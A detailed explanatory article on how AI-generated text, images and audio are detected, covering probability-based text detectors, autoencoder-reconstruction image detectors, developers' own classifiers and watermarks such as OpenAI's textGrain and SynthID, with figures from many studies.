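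Jabarian and Imas also tested an open-source RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 output, the kind of detector that had done well in 2019. At the same cut-off, it flagged 95% of the human passages. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, so in some categories it tended to rank human text as more machine-like than machine text. RoBERTa's earlier success over GPT-2 as a detector thus did not carry over when the generators changed.

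The research group Epoch AI repeated the exercise with detector versions from June 2026 and passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models were given only a short topic description, Pangram caught all 297 passages and GPTZero caught 295. Neither flagged any of 495 human-written passages. When the models were given five samples of an author's work and had to imitate the style, Pangram missed 10% of the passages and GPTZero missed 11%. Each missed about a quarter of the passages that imitated scientific writing.

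None of these three detectors has been publicly described as a copy of a model it is meant to catch. They can't be copies of Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini, because those models' developers keep the weights private. GPTZero's makers do not disclose its architecture, so it might have started as an open language model and happen to be related to some generators. But GPTZero and Pangram both attribute their detectors' accuracy to large and varied training data.

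A fine-tuned copy could improve very little on Pangram's detection of plainly prompted text, but much more on its detection of imitated scientific writing.

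## Do a model's own probabilities expose its text?

The simplest test that needs no trained classifier averages the log-probabilities a generator assigns to a text's tokens and flags the text if the average is above a threshold.

Mitchell and colleagues had five models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, continue the first 30 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and Reddit stories. Each model then scored its own continuations and the human originals. Average log-probability separated the two with an AUROC of 0.95 on stories, but only 0.83 on news and 0.82 on Wikipedia text. On news, the AUROC fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 to 0.77 for GPT-NeoX.

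The main weakness of the test is that a text's probability depends on its subject as well as its author. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity under the open model Falcon than average human text does. The request made those odd words likely, but a detector scores the text without the request. Conversely, a list of consecutive numbers is predictable even when a person writes it. Later methods therefore compare each text's log-probability with a baseline for that particular text.

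### DetectGPT

DetectGPT, the method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, gets its baseline from slightly altered versions of the text. It hides about 15% of the words, two at a time, and has a second model, T5, fill the gaps. It does this 100 times, and the source model then computes the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite. The detector subtracts the rewrites' average from the original's value:

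d(x) = log p(x) − mean log p(x̃)

Here x is the original, x̃ is a rewrite and p is the probability under the source model. The detector divides d by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities and flags the text if the result is above a threshold. Dividing by the standard deviation typically adds about 0.02 to the AUROC.

The idea is that the model picked its words because they were probable, so changing a few of them usually makes the text less probable. A person picks words for other reasons, so changing a few may raise or lower the text's probability.

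Suppose a machine-written passage has a log-probability of −120, and four rewrites of it have −124, −126, −127 and −131. The rewrites' mean is −127, so d is 7. Their standard deviation is about 2.9, which gives a score of 2.4. Now suppose a human passage of the same length has a log-probability of −110, and its rewrites have −106, −108, −113 and −115. Its d is 0.5 and its score is 0.1. The simple test would rank the human passage as more machine-like, because −110 is higher than −120, but DetectGPT ranks the two correctly.

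Mitchell and colleagues interpret d as a measure of curvature. If log-probability is the height of a landscape in which similar texts lie close together, machine text tends to sit near the top of a hill, where a step in any direction leads down. Human text is more often on a slope, where some steps lead up. For a smooth function f of one variable,

f(x) − ½[f(x + h) + f(x − h)] ≈ −½h² f″(x)

The left side is the height at x minus the average height a step away on either side. It is positive where the curve bends downwards. With many variables, averaging over random directions gives a quantity proportional to the negative of the sum of the second derivatives. For text this is only an approximation, because words are discrete and T5's rewrites are not perfectly random steps.

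DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news written by GPT-NeoX. The best earlier method, which uses the ranks of the tokens in the model's predictions instead of their probabilities, reached 0.81. On Wikipedia-style text by GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached only 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the rank method. On stories by GPT-NeoX, it did slightly worse than the rank method. For GPT-2, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.99 on all three kinds of text.

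Detection can also fail when the detector has the source model. *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested DetectGPT on text by the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2, with LLaMA 2 itself as the scorer. Even with 200 queries to the model per text, the AUROC was 0.71 on news, 0.53 on Wikipedia-style text and 0.46 on stories. The paper's own method scores only a few informative rewrites and estimates the scores of the others statistically. With three queries, it reached 0.86 on news and 0.81 on Wikipedia-style text. LLaMA 2's probabilities evidently contained information about the text's origin that DetectGPT did not extract.

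### Scoring with a different model

Mitchell and colleagues tested whether DetectGPT has to score a text with the model that wrote it, using all nine pairings of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J as source and scorer. DetectGPT worked best when a model scored its own text. However, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scorers on average than GPT-J, the largest of the three.

*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger version of this experiment, with 15 generators and 23 scorers. The best fully trained scorer overall was OPT-125M, a Facebook model with only 125 million weights. Its AUROC was on average 0.07 below the generators' scores on their own text. Some half-trained versions of another small model, Pythia-160M, came within 0.05 of the generators' scores, and detected GPT-J's text better than GPT-J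 itself did.

Larger scoring models were often worse at detection. On text by ChatGPT, whose probabilities were not available, OPT-125M had an AUROC of 0.81, while the larger OPT-6.7B from the same family had 0.58. Using a scoring model from the same family as the model that wrote the text helped a little. On text by OPT-6.7B, the AUROC was 0.91 for OPT-6.7B itself, 0.87 to 0.89 for other OPT models, and 0.84 for a small GPT-2.

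Mireshghallah and colleagues explain the success of small models by comparing the scores that large and small models give to text. A large model predicts human writing well, so it gives human text relatively high log-probability and curvature. It also gives lower values to text from models smaller than itself, so the gap between human and machine text shrinks or disappears. A small model gives lower values to human text and higher values to text from any model its own size or larger, which includes most generators. The researchers suggest that half-trained models do well for a similar reason, since they have not yet fitted their training data tightly.

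The part of this account about the generator's size is not fully convincing. It implies that OPT-6.7B should easily detect text by GPT-3, a far larger model, but OPT-6.7B reached only 0.67 on that text. The large model's better fit to human text may matter more.

A copy was still the best scorer on average in this experiment. But an investigator has to know which model might have written the text to pick the right copy. Without that knowledge, a small general-purpose scorer is a better choice than a large model that happens to resemble the one that wrote the text.

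### Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT is slow because the scoring model has to process about a hundred rewrites of each text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed the rewriting step. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token anyway, so the detector can compare the token in the text with all the alternatives at that position. The score is

(log p(x) − μ) / σ

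Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the text's total log-probability if each token were sampled from the model's predictions given the original text before it.

Suppose that at one position the model allows three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and the average, weighted by probability, is −1.03. This position adds 0.34 to the formula's numerator if the text contains the most likely token, and subtracts 0.58 if it contains the least likely one.

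When the same model is used in both roles, −μ is the sum of the model's entropies, so the method compares a text's log-probability with the model's uncertainty, the same two quantities as in Mudireddy and colleagues' proof about long texts. Text sampled from the model's full distribution should therefore score about zero on average, and cutting off unlikely tokens should raise the score. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, machine text typically scored around 3 and human text around 0, and detection depends only on that gap.

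The new method took 4 minutes to score news text from five models, while DetectGPT took 22 hours. It was also more accurate, and its accuracy depended less on having a copy of the generator. Bao and colleagues scored each generator's text once with the generator itself and once with GPT-Neo as a substitute. The table gives the average AUROC for the four generators other than GPT-Neo.

| Method | Scored by the source | Scored by a stand-in |
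|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.949 | 0.847 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.987 | 0.960 |

Using a copy of the model that wrote the text raised DetectGPT's AUROC by 0.10 and Fast-DetectGPT's by less than 0.03. The smaller gain still matters because it removes about two thirds of Fast-DetectGPT's shortfall from a perfect score.

Fast-DetectGPT can also use one model to supply the alternative tokens and another to score the text. On GPT-Neo's own text, it did slightly better when GPT-J supplied the alternatives (AUROC 0.998) than when GPT-Neo was used for both (0.994). Bao and colleagues used the same pair on text from OpenAI's closed models and got an average AUROC of 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4. On ChatGPT's stories, the method caught 87% of the machine texts while flagging 1% of the human ones.

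### Binoculars

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built to solve the capybara problem, also uses two models. Its score is a ratio:

B(x) = log PPL(x) / log X-PPL(x)

PPL is the text's perplexity under the first model, so the numerator is the average of −log p₁ over the text's tokens. The denominator is the logarithm of X-PPL, the cross-perplexity. To compute it, the detector takes −log p₁ for every possible next token at each position, weights each value by that token's probability under the second model, p₂, and adds them up, then averages these sums over the text. The numerator measures how surprising the text is under the first model, and the denominator measures how surprising it would be if the second model had chosen each token.

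Suppose p₁ gives three tokens the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and p₂ gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The expected surprise is then 1.08. If the text contains the most likely token under p₁, whose surprise is 0.69, the ratio for that position is 0.64. The ratio is 1.49 if the text contains the least likely token. Low scores indicate machine text.

By default, the first model is Falcon-7B-Instruct and the second is Falcon-7B, its base version. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the cut-off of 0.901, because its odd subject raised both the numerator and the denominator. Across several kinds of document, Binoculars caught more than 90% of texts by ChatGPT and other models at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Neither Falcon model had written the ChatGPT texts, so this was cross-detection.

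The second model substitutes for the missing human half of the likelihood ratio, but it estimates how predictable any writer would be at each point in the text, not how likely a person would be to write it. Hans and colleagues assume that people depart from the first model's predictions more than the second model does. Liu and colleagues subtract the base model's log-probability for the same tokens, which is closer to a true likelihood ratio. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both rely on machine text being more predictable than human text once the detector adjusts for the subject matter.

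### Newer generators

That assumption often fails for more recent models, and results vary greatly between datasets. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running many detectors, includes two sets of GPT-4o stories based on the same collection of writing prompts. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 on one and 0.83 on the other. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), Wu, Cheung and colleagues found the usual ranking of methods reversed on essays by six older chat models. Average log-probability scored 0.96, Fast-DetectGPT 0.69 and DetectGPT 0.44.

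*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on three collections of unedited human and machine text, using Falcon models as scorers. CPD, in the last row, is the paper's own method.

| Method | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
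| CPD | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On GEN, the three older methods did worse than guessing. The collection contains text by eight generators, and whether machine text looks more or less predictable than human text depends on which one wrote it. Falcon's average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.03 on text by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which means that this text was almost always less predictable than human text. On text by the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the AUROC was 0.78. Reversing the ranking would give an excellent detector for the first model but a poor one for the second, so one would need to know the generator to choose the direction.

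CPD (context perturbation discrepancy) shows that probabilities still contain useful evidence. It scores each token twice with the same model, once given all the preceding text and once given only the previous token. The difference between the two scores measures how much the earlier context helped predict the token. CPD subtracts the difference expected at that position from the model's predictions, adds up the results and divides by their expected spread. Removing the subtraction lowered the AUROC by more than 0.3 on all three collections.

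CPD has limits too. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 80% of machine-written texts on average, but only 37% of those written by GPT-OSS-20B. Switching the scorer from Falcon-7B to Falcon-7B-Instruct lowered its AUROC on GEN from 0.94 to 0.80, mainly because human texts scored higher. On DetectRL-X, deleting characters from the machine-written texts reduced the share it caught from 66% to 21%.

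The older methods do even worse on deliberately disguised text. *Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested detectors on text from six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, written under 36 kinds of instruction designed to defeat detection, such as swapping synonyms or translating through several languages. Fast-DetectGPT scored an AUROC of 0.46 and Binoculars 0.49. The paper's own classifier, trained on 500 pairs of texts using both token probabilities and the network's internal features, scored 0.83. On ordinary generated text from another benchmark, it scored over 0.99, compared with 0.78 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.64 for DetectGPT.

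Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, may explain part of this pattern. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared how base models and their post-trained versions continued the same human-written openings. Good detectors flagged the post-trained versions' text far more often. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a trained detector that uses variations in surprise was 97.3% accurate on a base model's text and made no errors on text from versions trained on human preferences or trained to reason before answering.

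Not all the evidence agrees. In four pairs of base and instruction-trained models, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found no significant difference in how far the two versions' style departs from human style. It traces the typical AI style to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text.

If post-training moves a model's writing away from human writing, a trained classifier can learn the difference, whatever it is. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars benefit only if the new style is also more predictable to the scoring model. An old base model such as Falcon may assign low probability to a new assistant's habits of writing, while a copy of the assistant would probably assign them higher probability. A copy could be more useful for scoring today's models than it was in 2023, but the experiments with Falcon can't confirm this.

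### Access to the probabilities

Outsiders can't easily run that test on the leading closed models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google offered log-probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped offering them from version 3.0 Pro onwards, and that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. Some companies that still provide them now show fewer alternative tokens.

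Even the remaining access may be of the wrong kind, because a detector needs probabilities for text that the user supplies. According to *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), some services give probabilities only for tokens the model generates.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about sharing log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that researchers have used them to reconstruct hidden prompts and work out details of a model's internal structure.

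Outsiders have tried to work around the restrictions. *Glimpse* (2024) takes the few probabilities a service does reveal and estimates the rest of the distribution, so that Fast-DetectGPT can use a proprietary model as its scorer. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) handles models that reveal no probabilities. It has the model continue each prefix of the text many times and counts how often the actual next token appears. A token with a probability of one in a thousand appears only about once in a thousand samples, and taking a thousand samples for each token of a 500-token essay would require half a million. A token that never appears gets an estimated probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

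Researchers can also adjust an open model to behave more like the hidden generator. In *kNNProxy* (2026), every adjustment tested improved Fast-DetectGPT on a mixed benchmark. But one lowered Binoculars' AUROC by 11%, to 0.87, so imitating the generator more closely does not help every method.

The company that runs a model has none of these difficulties. Bao and colleagues suggest that providers of closed models could compute the Fast-DetectGPT score and offer it as a service at little extra cost. Users would get the benefit of a copy without seeing its weights or full probabilities, but people trying to evade detection could also use the service to test their edits. The 2026 comparisons by Tang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues provide little evidence of how accurate such a service would be, because they used small open models instead of the generators themselves to compute the older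 methods' scores.

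## Can image and audio generators spot their own products?

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each step. Unlike a language model, a diffusion model doesn't directly compute the probability of what it produces (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection*). Researchers therefore tend to test how closely the generator can reproduce a picture.

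### Reconstruction with an autoencoder

Removing noise from every pixel of a large image is slow, so generators such as the open model Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version. These latent diffusion models contain a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder turns an image into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder reduces a 512-by-512 image from about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000. To make a new picture, the model turns noise into a latent and passes it to the decoder.

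The decoder can't produce every possible image, because latents hold too little information. A generated picture came out of the decoder, so it is one of the images the decoder can produce, but a photograph almost never is. Passing a photograph through the encoder and decoder therefore returns a similar image with some of the fine detail changed or lost.

Rounding works in a similar way. Suppose an autoencoder could store brightness only to the nearest ten. A photograph with pixels of 143, 87 and 212 would come back as 140, 90 and 210, a total error of 8. A generated image would already consist of multiples of ten and would come back unchanged. Real autoencoders alter even their own images slightly on each pass, but usually less than they alter photographs.

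Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) turned this into a detector in *AEROBLADE*. For a generator i with encoder Eᵢ and decoder Dᵢ, the reconstruction error of an image x is

Δᵢ(x) = d(x, Dᵢ(Eᵢ(x)))

Here d measures the difference between two images. Ricker and colleagues got their best results with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to each image and matches human judgements of similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does. An investigator rarely knows which generator to suspect, so AEROBLADE computes the error with several autoencoders and keeps the smallest:

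Δ_min(x) = minᵢ Δᵢ(x)

A low value suggests that the image is generated. The method needs no training, only a cut-off.

Ricker and colleagues tested it on 1,000 real images from the web and 1,000 images from each of seven generators: three versions of Stable Diffusion, three of the commercial service Midjourney, and Kandinsky 2.1. They used the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky. The table shows the average precision for four of the generators. Average precision measures how consistently a detector ranks generated images above real ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

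| Autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.992 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.933 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.716 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.998 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.543 | 0.623 | 0.999 | 0.882 |
| Smallest error of the three | 0.979 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

A generator's own autoencoder was always the best at detecting its images, and Kandinsky's was barely better than guessing on images from Stable Diffusion 1.1. Using the smallest error from any of the autoencoders was almost as accurate as using the matching one. Across all seven generators, this method had a mean average precision of 0.992 and caught at least 96% of each generator's images at a false positive rate of 5%. Midjourney's developer has not released its autoencoder, but Stable Diffusion 2's worked almost perfectly on Midjourney images, probably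 because the two autoencoders are similar.

AEROBLADE copies only the generator's autoencoder and leaves out the denoising network, which decides what the picture will show. When Ricker and colleagues added one or two denoising steps to the reconstruction, detection stayed about the same, and with more steps it got worse. They suggest that a company could publish its autoencoder to help people detect its images, while keeping the more valuable denoising network private.

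The error can also show where someone has altered a photograph. Ricker and colleagues had Stable Diffusion fill in a rectangle of a real photograph, and the rectangle stood out on an error map because the error there was so low.

Smooth areas are hard to classify because an autoencoder reproduces them well whether the image is real or generated. This makes generated logos harder to tell from real ones, and a slightly blurred photograph can be mistaken for a generated image. When Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, set AEROBLADE's cut-off to flag 5% of ordinary photographs, it flagged 48% of mildly blurred ones.

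### How exact the copy has to be

Pandey also tested how closely an autoencoder has to match the generator's own. The test passed each image through an autoencoder once and measured how much this changed the image's representation in DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. For each generator, Pandey compared 200 generated images with 200 photographs shrunk to the same size, and set the cut-off to flag 5% of the photographs.

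Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2 share an encoder, and version 2's decoder is a fine-tuned version of the older one. The older decoder detected 99% of version 1.4's images, while the newer one detected 26%. The difference was even larger with Stable Diffusion XL, a later model. Pandey predicted that an autoencoder published for this model would detect its images, but it detected only 7%. Another version of the autoencoder in the model's official files, with slightly different weights, detected all 200 images. Pandey identified this version only after the first test had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, but chance can hardly explain a rise from 7% to 100%.

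Fast-DetectGPT, by contrast, lost little accuracy when a substitute model scored the text. The reconstruction test depends on fine pixel patterns that a particular decoder leaves, and even a closely related one may not reproduce them.

Images from other generator families are even harder to detect. DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, two older OpenAI models, generate pixels without an autoencoder, and none of the eight autoencoders Pandey tried detected more than 44% of their images. None detected more than 8.5% of images from Adobe's Firefly, whose design is not public. For DALL-E 3, the decoder that OpenAI has released detected only 34.5% of images. That decoder adds noise, so even an exact copy might not return an image unchanged. OpenAI's online service might also have used a different version.

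A trained classifier can detect images from generators whose autoencoders differ from the one used to make its training data. Vesnin, Levshun and Chechulin collected about two million pieces of real images for *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* (2024) and passed a million of them through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They trained networks to tell the originals from the reconstructions, without using any generated images. Their best network caught at least 97% of the images from each of 12 generators, including several with different autoencoders, and flagged only 0.02% of ordinary real images. On the same collection, AEROBLADE had an AUROC of 0.54.

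These results are compatible with Pandey's if decoders leave some shared traces and some that are specific to each decoder. A classifier can learn the shared traces from a million examples, while a test of how little an image changes depends mostly on the specific ones.

Both kinds of trace are fragile. When Vesnin and colleagues halved the width and height of the images, their best network detected at most about 6% of the images from any generator. Pandey trained a similar detector on photographs and their reconstructions, and a mild blur lowered its detection rate on generated images from 88% to 61%. On Chameleon, a collection of web images, Pandey's detector caught 34% of the generated ones, while a classifier trained on 162,000 generated images caught 84%. Websites routinely resize and compress uploads, so an ordinary classifier is the better choice for pictures found online.

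The two approaches complement each other. One version of Pandey's detector also compares each image with its reconstruction. Adding together its score and the ordinary classifier's raised the detection rate from 84% to 87% on Chameleon and from 80% to 92% on a collection of nine generators.

### Running the whole diffusion process

An earlier method, DIRE, uses the denoising network as well. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*. A diffusion model normally starts from noise and ends with a picture. DIRE first runs a version of this process backwards, in 20 steps by default, to find the noise that would lead to the given image. It then runs the process forwards from that noise and subtracts the result from the original:

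DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

I is the inversion into noise and R is the reconstruction. The result is a map with one error for each pixel. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on these maps to separate real images from generated ones. They used one diffusion model, ADM, for all the reconstructions, hoping that it would also reproduce images from other diffusion models more easily than photographs. They reported that the classifier had high accuracy on images from models not used in its training.

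Ricker and colleagues could not reproduce this. With the published code and weights, DIRE flagged almost every image as generated, including the real ones, and its average precision was between 0.46 and 0.51. They suspected a mistake in how the training data had been stored. The error maps of real images were apparently in JPEG, which discards fine detail, while those of generated images were in PNG, which keeps it. A classifier could then score well by recognising the file format. According to Xu and colleagues, DIRE did rely heavily on this difference.

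Other test collections have similar flaws. Pandey noticed that all 14,863 real images in Chameleon are 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images is. Width alone is therefore enough to separate the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly.

Published scores for the same method can differ widely. *FIRE* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a rival method, gave AEROBLADE scores of at least 97% on bedroom pictures by several diffusion models. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) later put AEROBLADE's accuracy at about 50% on bedroom pictures by many of the same models. The later paper used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for every rival method, which may be unfair to AEROBLADE because its raw error has no natural midpoint. But the high scores are suspicious too. Some of the models, including ADM,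 have no autoencoder, so the principle behind AEROBLADE gives no grounds to expect near-perfect detection of their images.

The choice of generator also matters for methods that use the full diffusion process. Xu and colleagues report that detectors based on Stable Diffusion's reconstructions often do poorly on images from generative adversarial networks. They also note that some reconstruction methods work on images from other families of generators, and that nobody has yet explained why.

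### When generated images get closer to photographs

As generators improve, the set of images they can produce comes closer to the set of real photographs. Qi and colleagues argue that this undermines reconstruction, because every reconstruction also adds some random error. They write the reconstruction of an image x as

R(x) = Π(x) + δ(x)

Π(x) is the closest image to x that the generator can produce, and δ(x) is the random error in the reconstruction. A generated image is its own closest match, so its reconstruction error is |δ(x)|. For a photograph, the error is |x − Π(x) − δ(x)|. If the generator is weak, the gap x − Π(x) is large and the photograph's error is noticeably higher. As the generator improves, the gap becomes small compared with the random error, and the two kinds of image get similar scores. A perfect generator would leave no gap, and no detector could do better than guessing.

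Their remedy is to reconstruct the image twice. Let x′ be the reconstruction of x, and x″ the reconstruction of x′. The new measure is the difference between the two errors:

Δ²(x) = |x − x′| − |x′ − x″|

Suppose random error lowers a pixel's brightness by 5 in each reconstruction. In a generated image, a brightness of 100 falls to 95 and then to 90, so both errors are 5 and their difference is 0. A photograph also has a brightness of 100, but the closest image the generator can produce has 99, so the reconstructions give 94 and then 89. The errors are 6 and 5, and their difference of 1 equals the gap between the photograph and that closest image. If the random error varies from picture to picture, one can tell very little from a first error of 6 but can still learn something from a difference of 1.

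The random error cancels only if it is nearly the same both times. Qi and colleagues assume this for images that change little between passes. Economists use the same method, called difference-in-differences, to separate a policy's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

The full detector trains one classifier on the first error and another on the difference, and labels an image real only if both classifiers do. Qi and colleagues compared it with DIRE, using ADM for the reconstructions in both. Both methods were 99.4% accurate when trained on 40,000 real images and 40,000 generated by ADM. When trained on 10,000 real images and 10,000 generated by Kandinsky 3, the new method averaged 94.6% accuracy and DIRE 93.0%. With Stable Diffusion XL in place of Kandinsky, the averages were 96.4% and 94.8%. The gain in accuracy was about 1.6 percentage points in each case. Qi and colleagues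 report gains of 20% to 30%, which are reductions in the number of errors.

The results also don't show the decline that the theory predicts. DIRE was still more than 99% accurate in all three training settings on the newest generators tested, including Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade. It did worst on older models' pictures of bedrooms, a subject missing from the smaller training sets. The second reconstruction seems to have helped the detector cope with unfamiliar subjects more than with unusually realistic images. A test on the strongest generators of 2026 would be more informative.

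*RED* (2026), another reconstruction method, rebuilds an image in stages from coarse to fine, and reports the highest average accuracy on six benchmarks among the detectors it compared. However, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) found in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that changes too small to see can make such detectors accept generated images as real.

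### Developers' own classifiers

OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (May 2024) announced a classifier for images made by DALL-E 3. Quartz reported that, in internal tests, the classifier caught about 98% of DALL-E 3's images and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of images that were not AI-generated. Compression and cropping had little effect on it, but some other changes had more. It flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other companies' generators, so it was not a general test for AI images.

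This is much better than the 34.5% Pandey got with DALL-E 3's released decoder, although the test images were different. A classifier trained on enough DALL-E 3 images could do as well without sharing any of the generator's weights, so the result doesn't show that a copy of the generator makes a good detector.

OpenAI had already withdrawn a classifier for AI-written text that missed its accuracy goals. According to Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, this experience led OpenAI to release its image classifier slowly. ElevenLabs, a synthetic voice company, had released a classifier for its own audio in 2023.

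By 2026 OpenAI had moved to a different method, which looks for marks that it deliberately adds to its products. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) calls the 2024 classifier an initial research preview and introduces a public checking tool that builds on lessons from it. The tool now accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and OpenAI designed it to recognise only output from OpenAI's own tools.

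### Watermarks

The detectors described so far look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, and a copy of the generator can help find them. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds during generation. Detecting it typically requires a secret key, which the developer can store separately from the model's weights.

In October 2026, OpenAI began watermarking the text that ChatGPT writes for users in the European Union, to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to OpenAI, its method, textGrain, creates several adjusted sets of the model's next-token probabilities, which average out to the original probabilities. At each step, a secret key determines which set to use, and the model picks a token at random according to that set.

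Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "big" 0.4. One adjusted set might have 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.4 and 0.6. If the key selects each set half the time, "large" still appears in 60% of cases overall, but someone with the key knows which word the system favoured at each point. Watermarked text contains the favoured word 80% of the time with the first set and 60% with the second, or 70% on average. In text written without the key, the figure is 50%, however much the writer prefers one word, because the key favours each word equally often. Over a hundred such choices, watermarked text would contain about 70 favoured words, while only about one unmarked text in a hundred would reach 62.

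A copy of the model can't find this pattern without the key. It computes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the words appear in those proportions with or without a watermark. A detector with the key only has to know how often the words would match the key by chance. It doesn't have to estimate how likely a person was to write the passage, so the method would work even if the model wrote exactly as people do.

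The watermark works only when the model has a real choice of words. Answers to mathematics problems, code, and passages that the user asked the model to copy leave little room for variation, and short texts contain too few choices. The EU's code of practice therefore doesn't require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs under 200 tokens (about 150 English words). Heavy paraphrasing or translation can remove the watermark.

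OpenAI tested its watermark detector on answers to 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 69% of watermarked texts in Spanish, the best result, and 42% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI strengthened the watermark for languages below 60%. The detection rates are far below those Jabarian and Imas measured for Pangram, which needs no cooperation from the developer. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but watermark detection is not yet more sensitive than Pangram for ordinary prose.

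OpenAI considered two existing text watermarks, TextSeal and Google DeepMind's SynthID, but wanted more control over the balance between detection and variety in the model's answers. In OpenAI's own tests, its textGrain watermark was detected in a similar or higher share of watermarked texts than SynthID was. Customers worldwide who build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on, but only approved research and academic institutions can use the detector, so a teacher can't use it to check an essay.

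OpenAI added the SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. The signal is embedded in an image's pixels or, inaudibly, in the sound of an audio clip. It can survive a screenshot or light editing, but heavy cropping or compression may destroy it. Detection in audio is most reliable for clips of 10 to 60 seconds.

OpenAI also attaches Content Credentials to images and PDFs. These are signed records of where a file came from and which tools have changed it. They hold more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot or a change of file format can remove them.

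An OpenAI watermark means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the item, but it doesn't show how much of the item the tool made. An essay that a student wrote and ChatGPT polished could have the same watermark as one that ChatGPT wrote alone. If the checker finds no watermark, the item may still come from OpenAI, because the watermark may have been lost or the product may not have added one, or it may come from another company's model.

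Watermarking can also miss the output of open models, because people who run a model on their own computers can switch off its built-in watermark, as Vesnin and colleagues point out. But the autoencoders of these models are public, which helps detection by reconstruction because it works best with the exact autoencoder. Outsiders usually lack the autoencoder of a closed model, but the company that runs it controls every output and can watermark it.

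## Can a chatbot recognise its own writing when asked?

Anyone can paste a text into a chatbot and ask whether a machine, or the chatbot itself, wrote it. But the answer may have little to do with the probabilities the model assigns to the text.

### Having probabilities and reporting them

A chatbot usually has no record of what it wrote in other conversations, so it has to judge a pasted text by reading it. As it reads, it computes a probability for every token, but the program that runs it uses probabilities only to choose new tokens and doesn't give the model the ones for the pasted text. Some information about the model's predictions stays in its activations, the numbers its layers compute, but the model would have to learn to use that information to judge authorship.

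*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares a model's word probabilities with its answers to prompts. For example, given the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", one can look up the probabilities the model gives to "is" and "are" as the next word, or show it the phrase and ask which word should come next. A model that could report its probabilities perfectly would give the same result both ways. In the six models tested, the results often differed, and they differed more when the question was less like plain next-word prediction.

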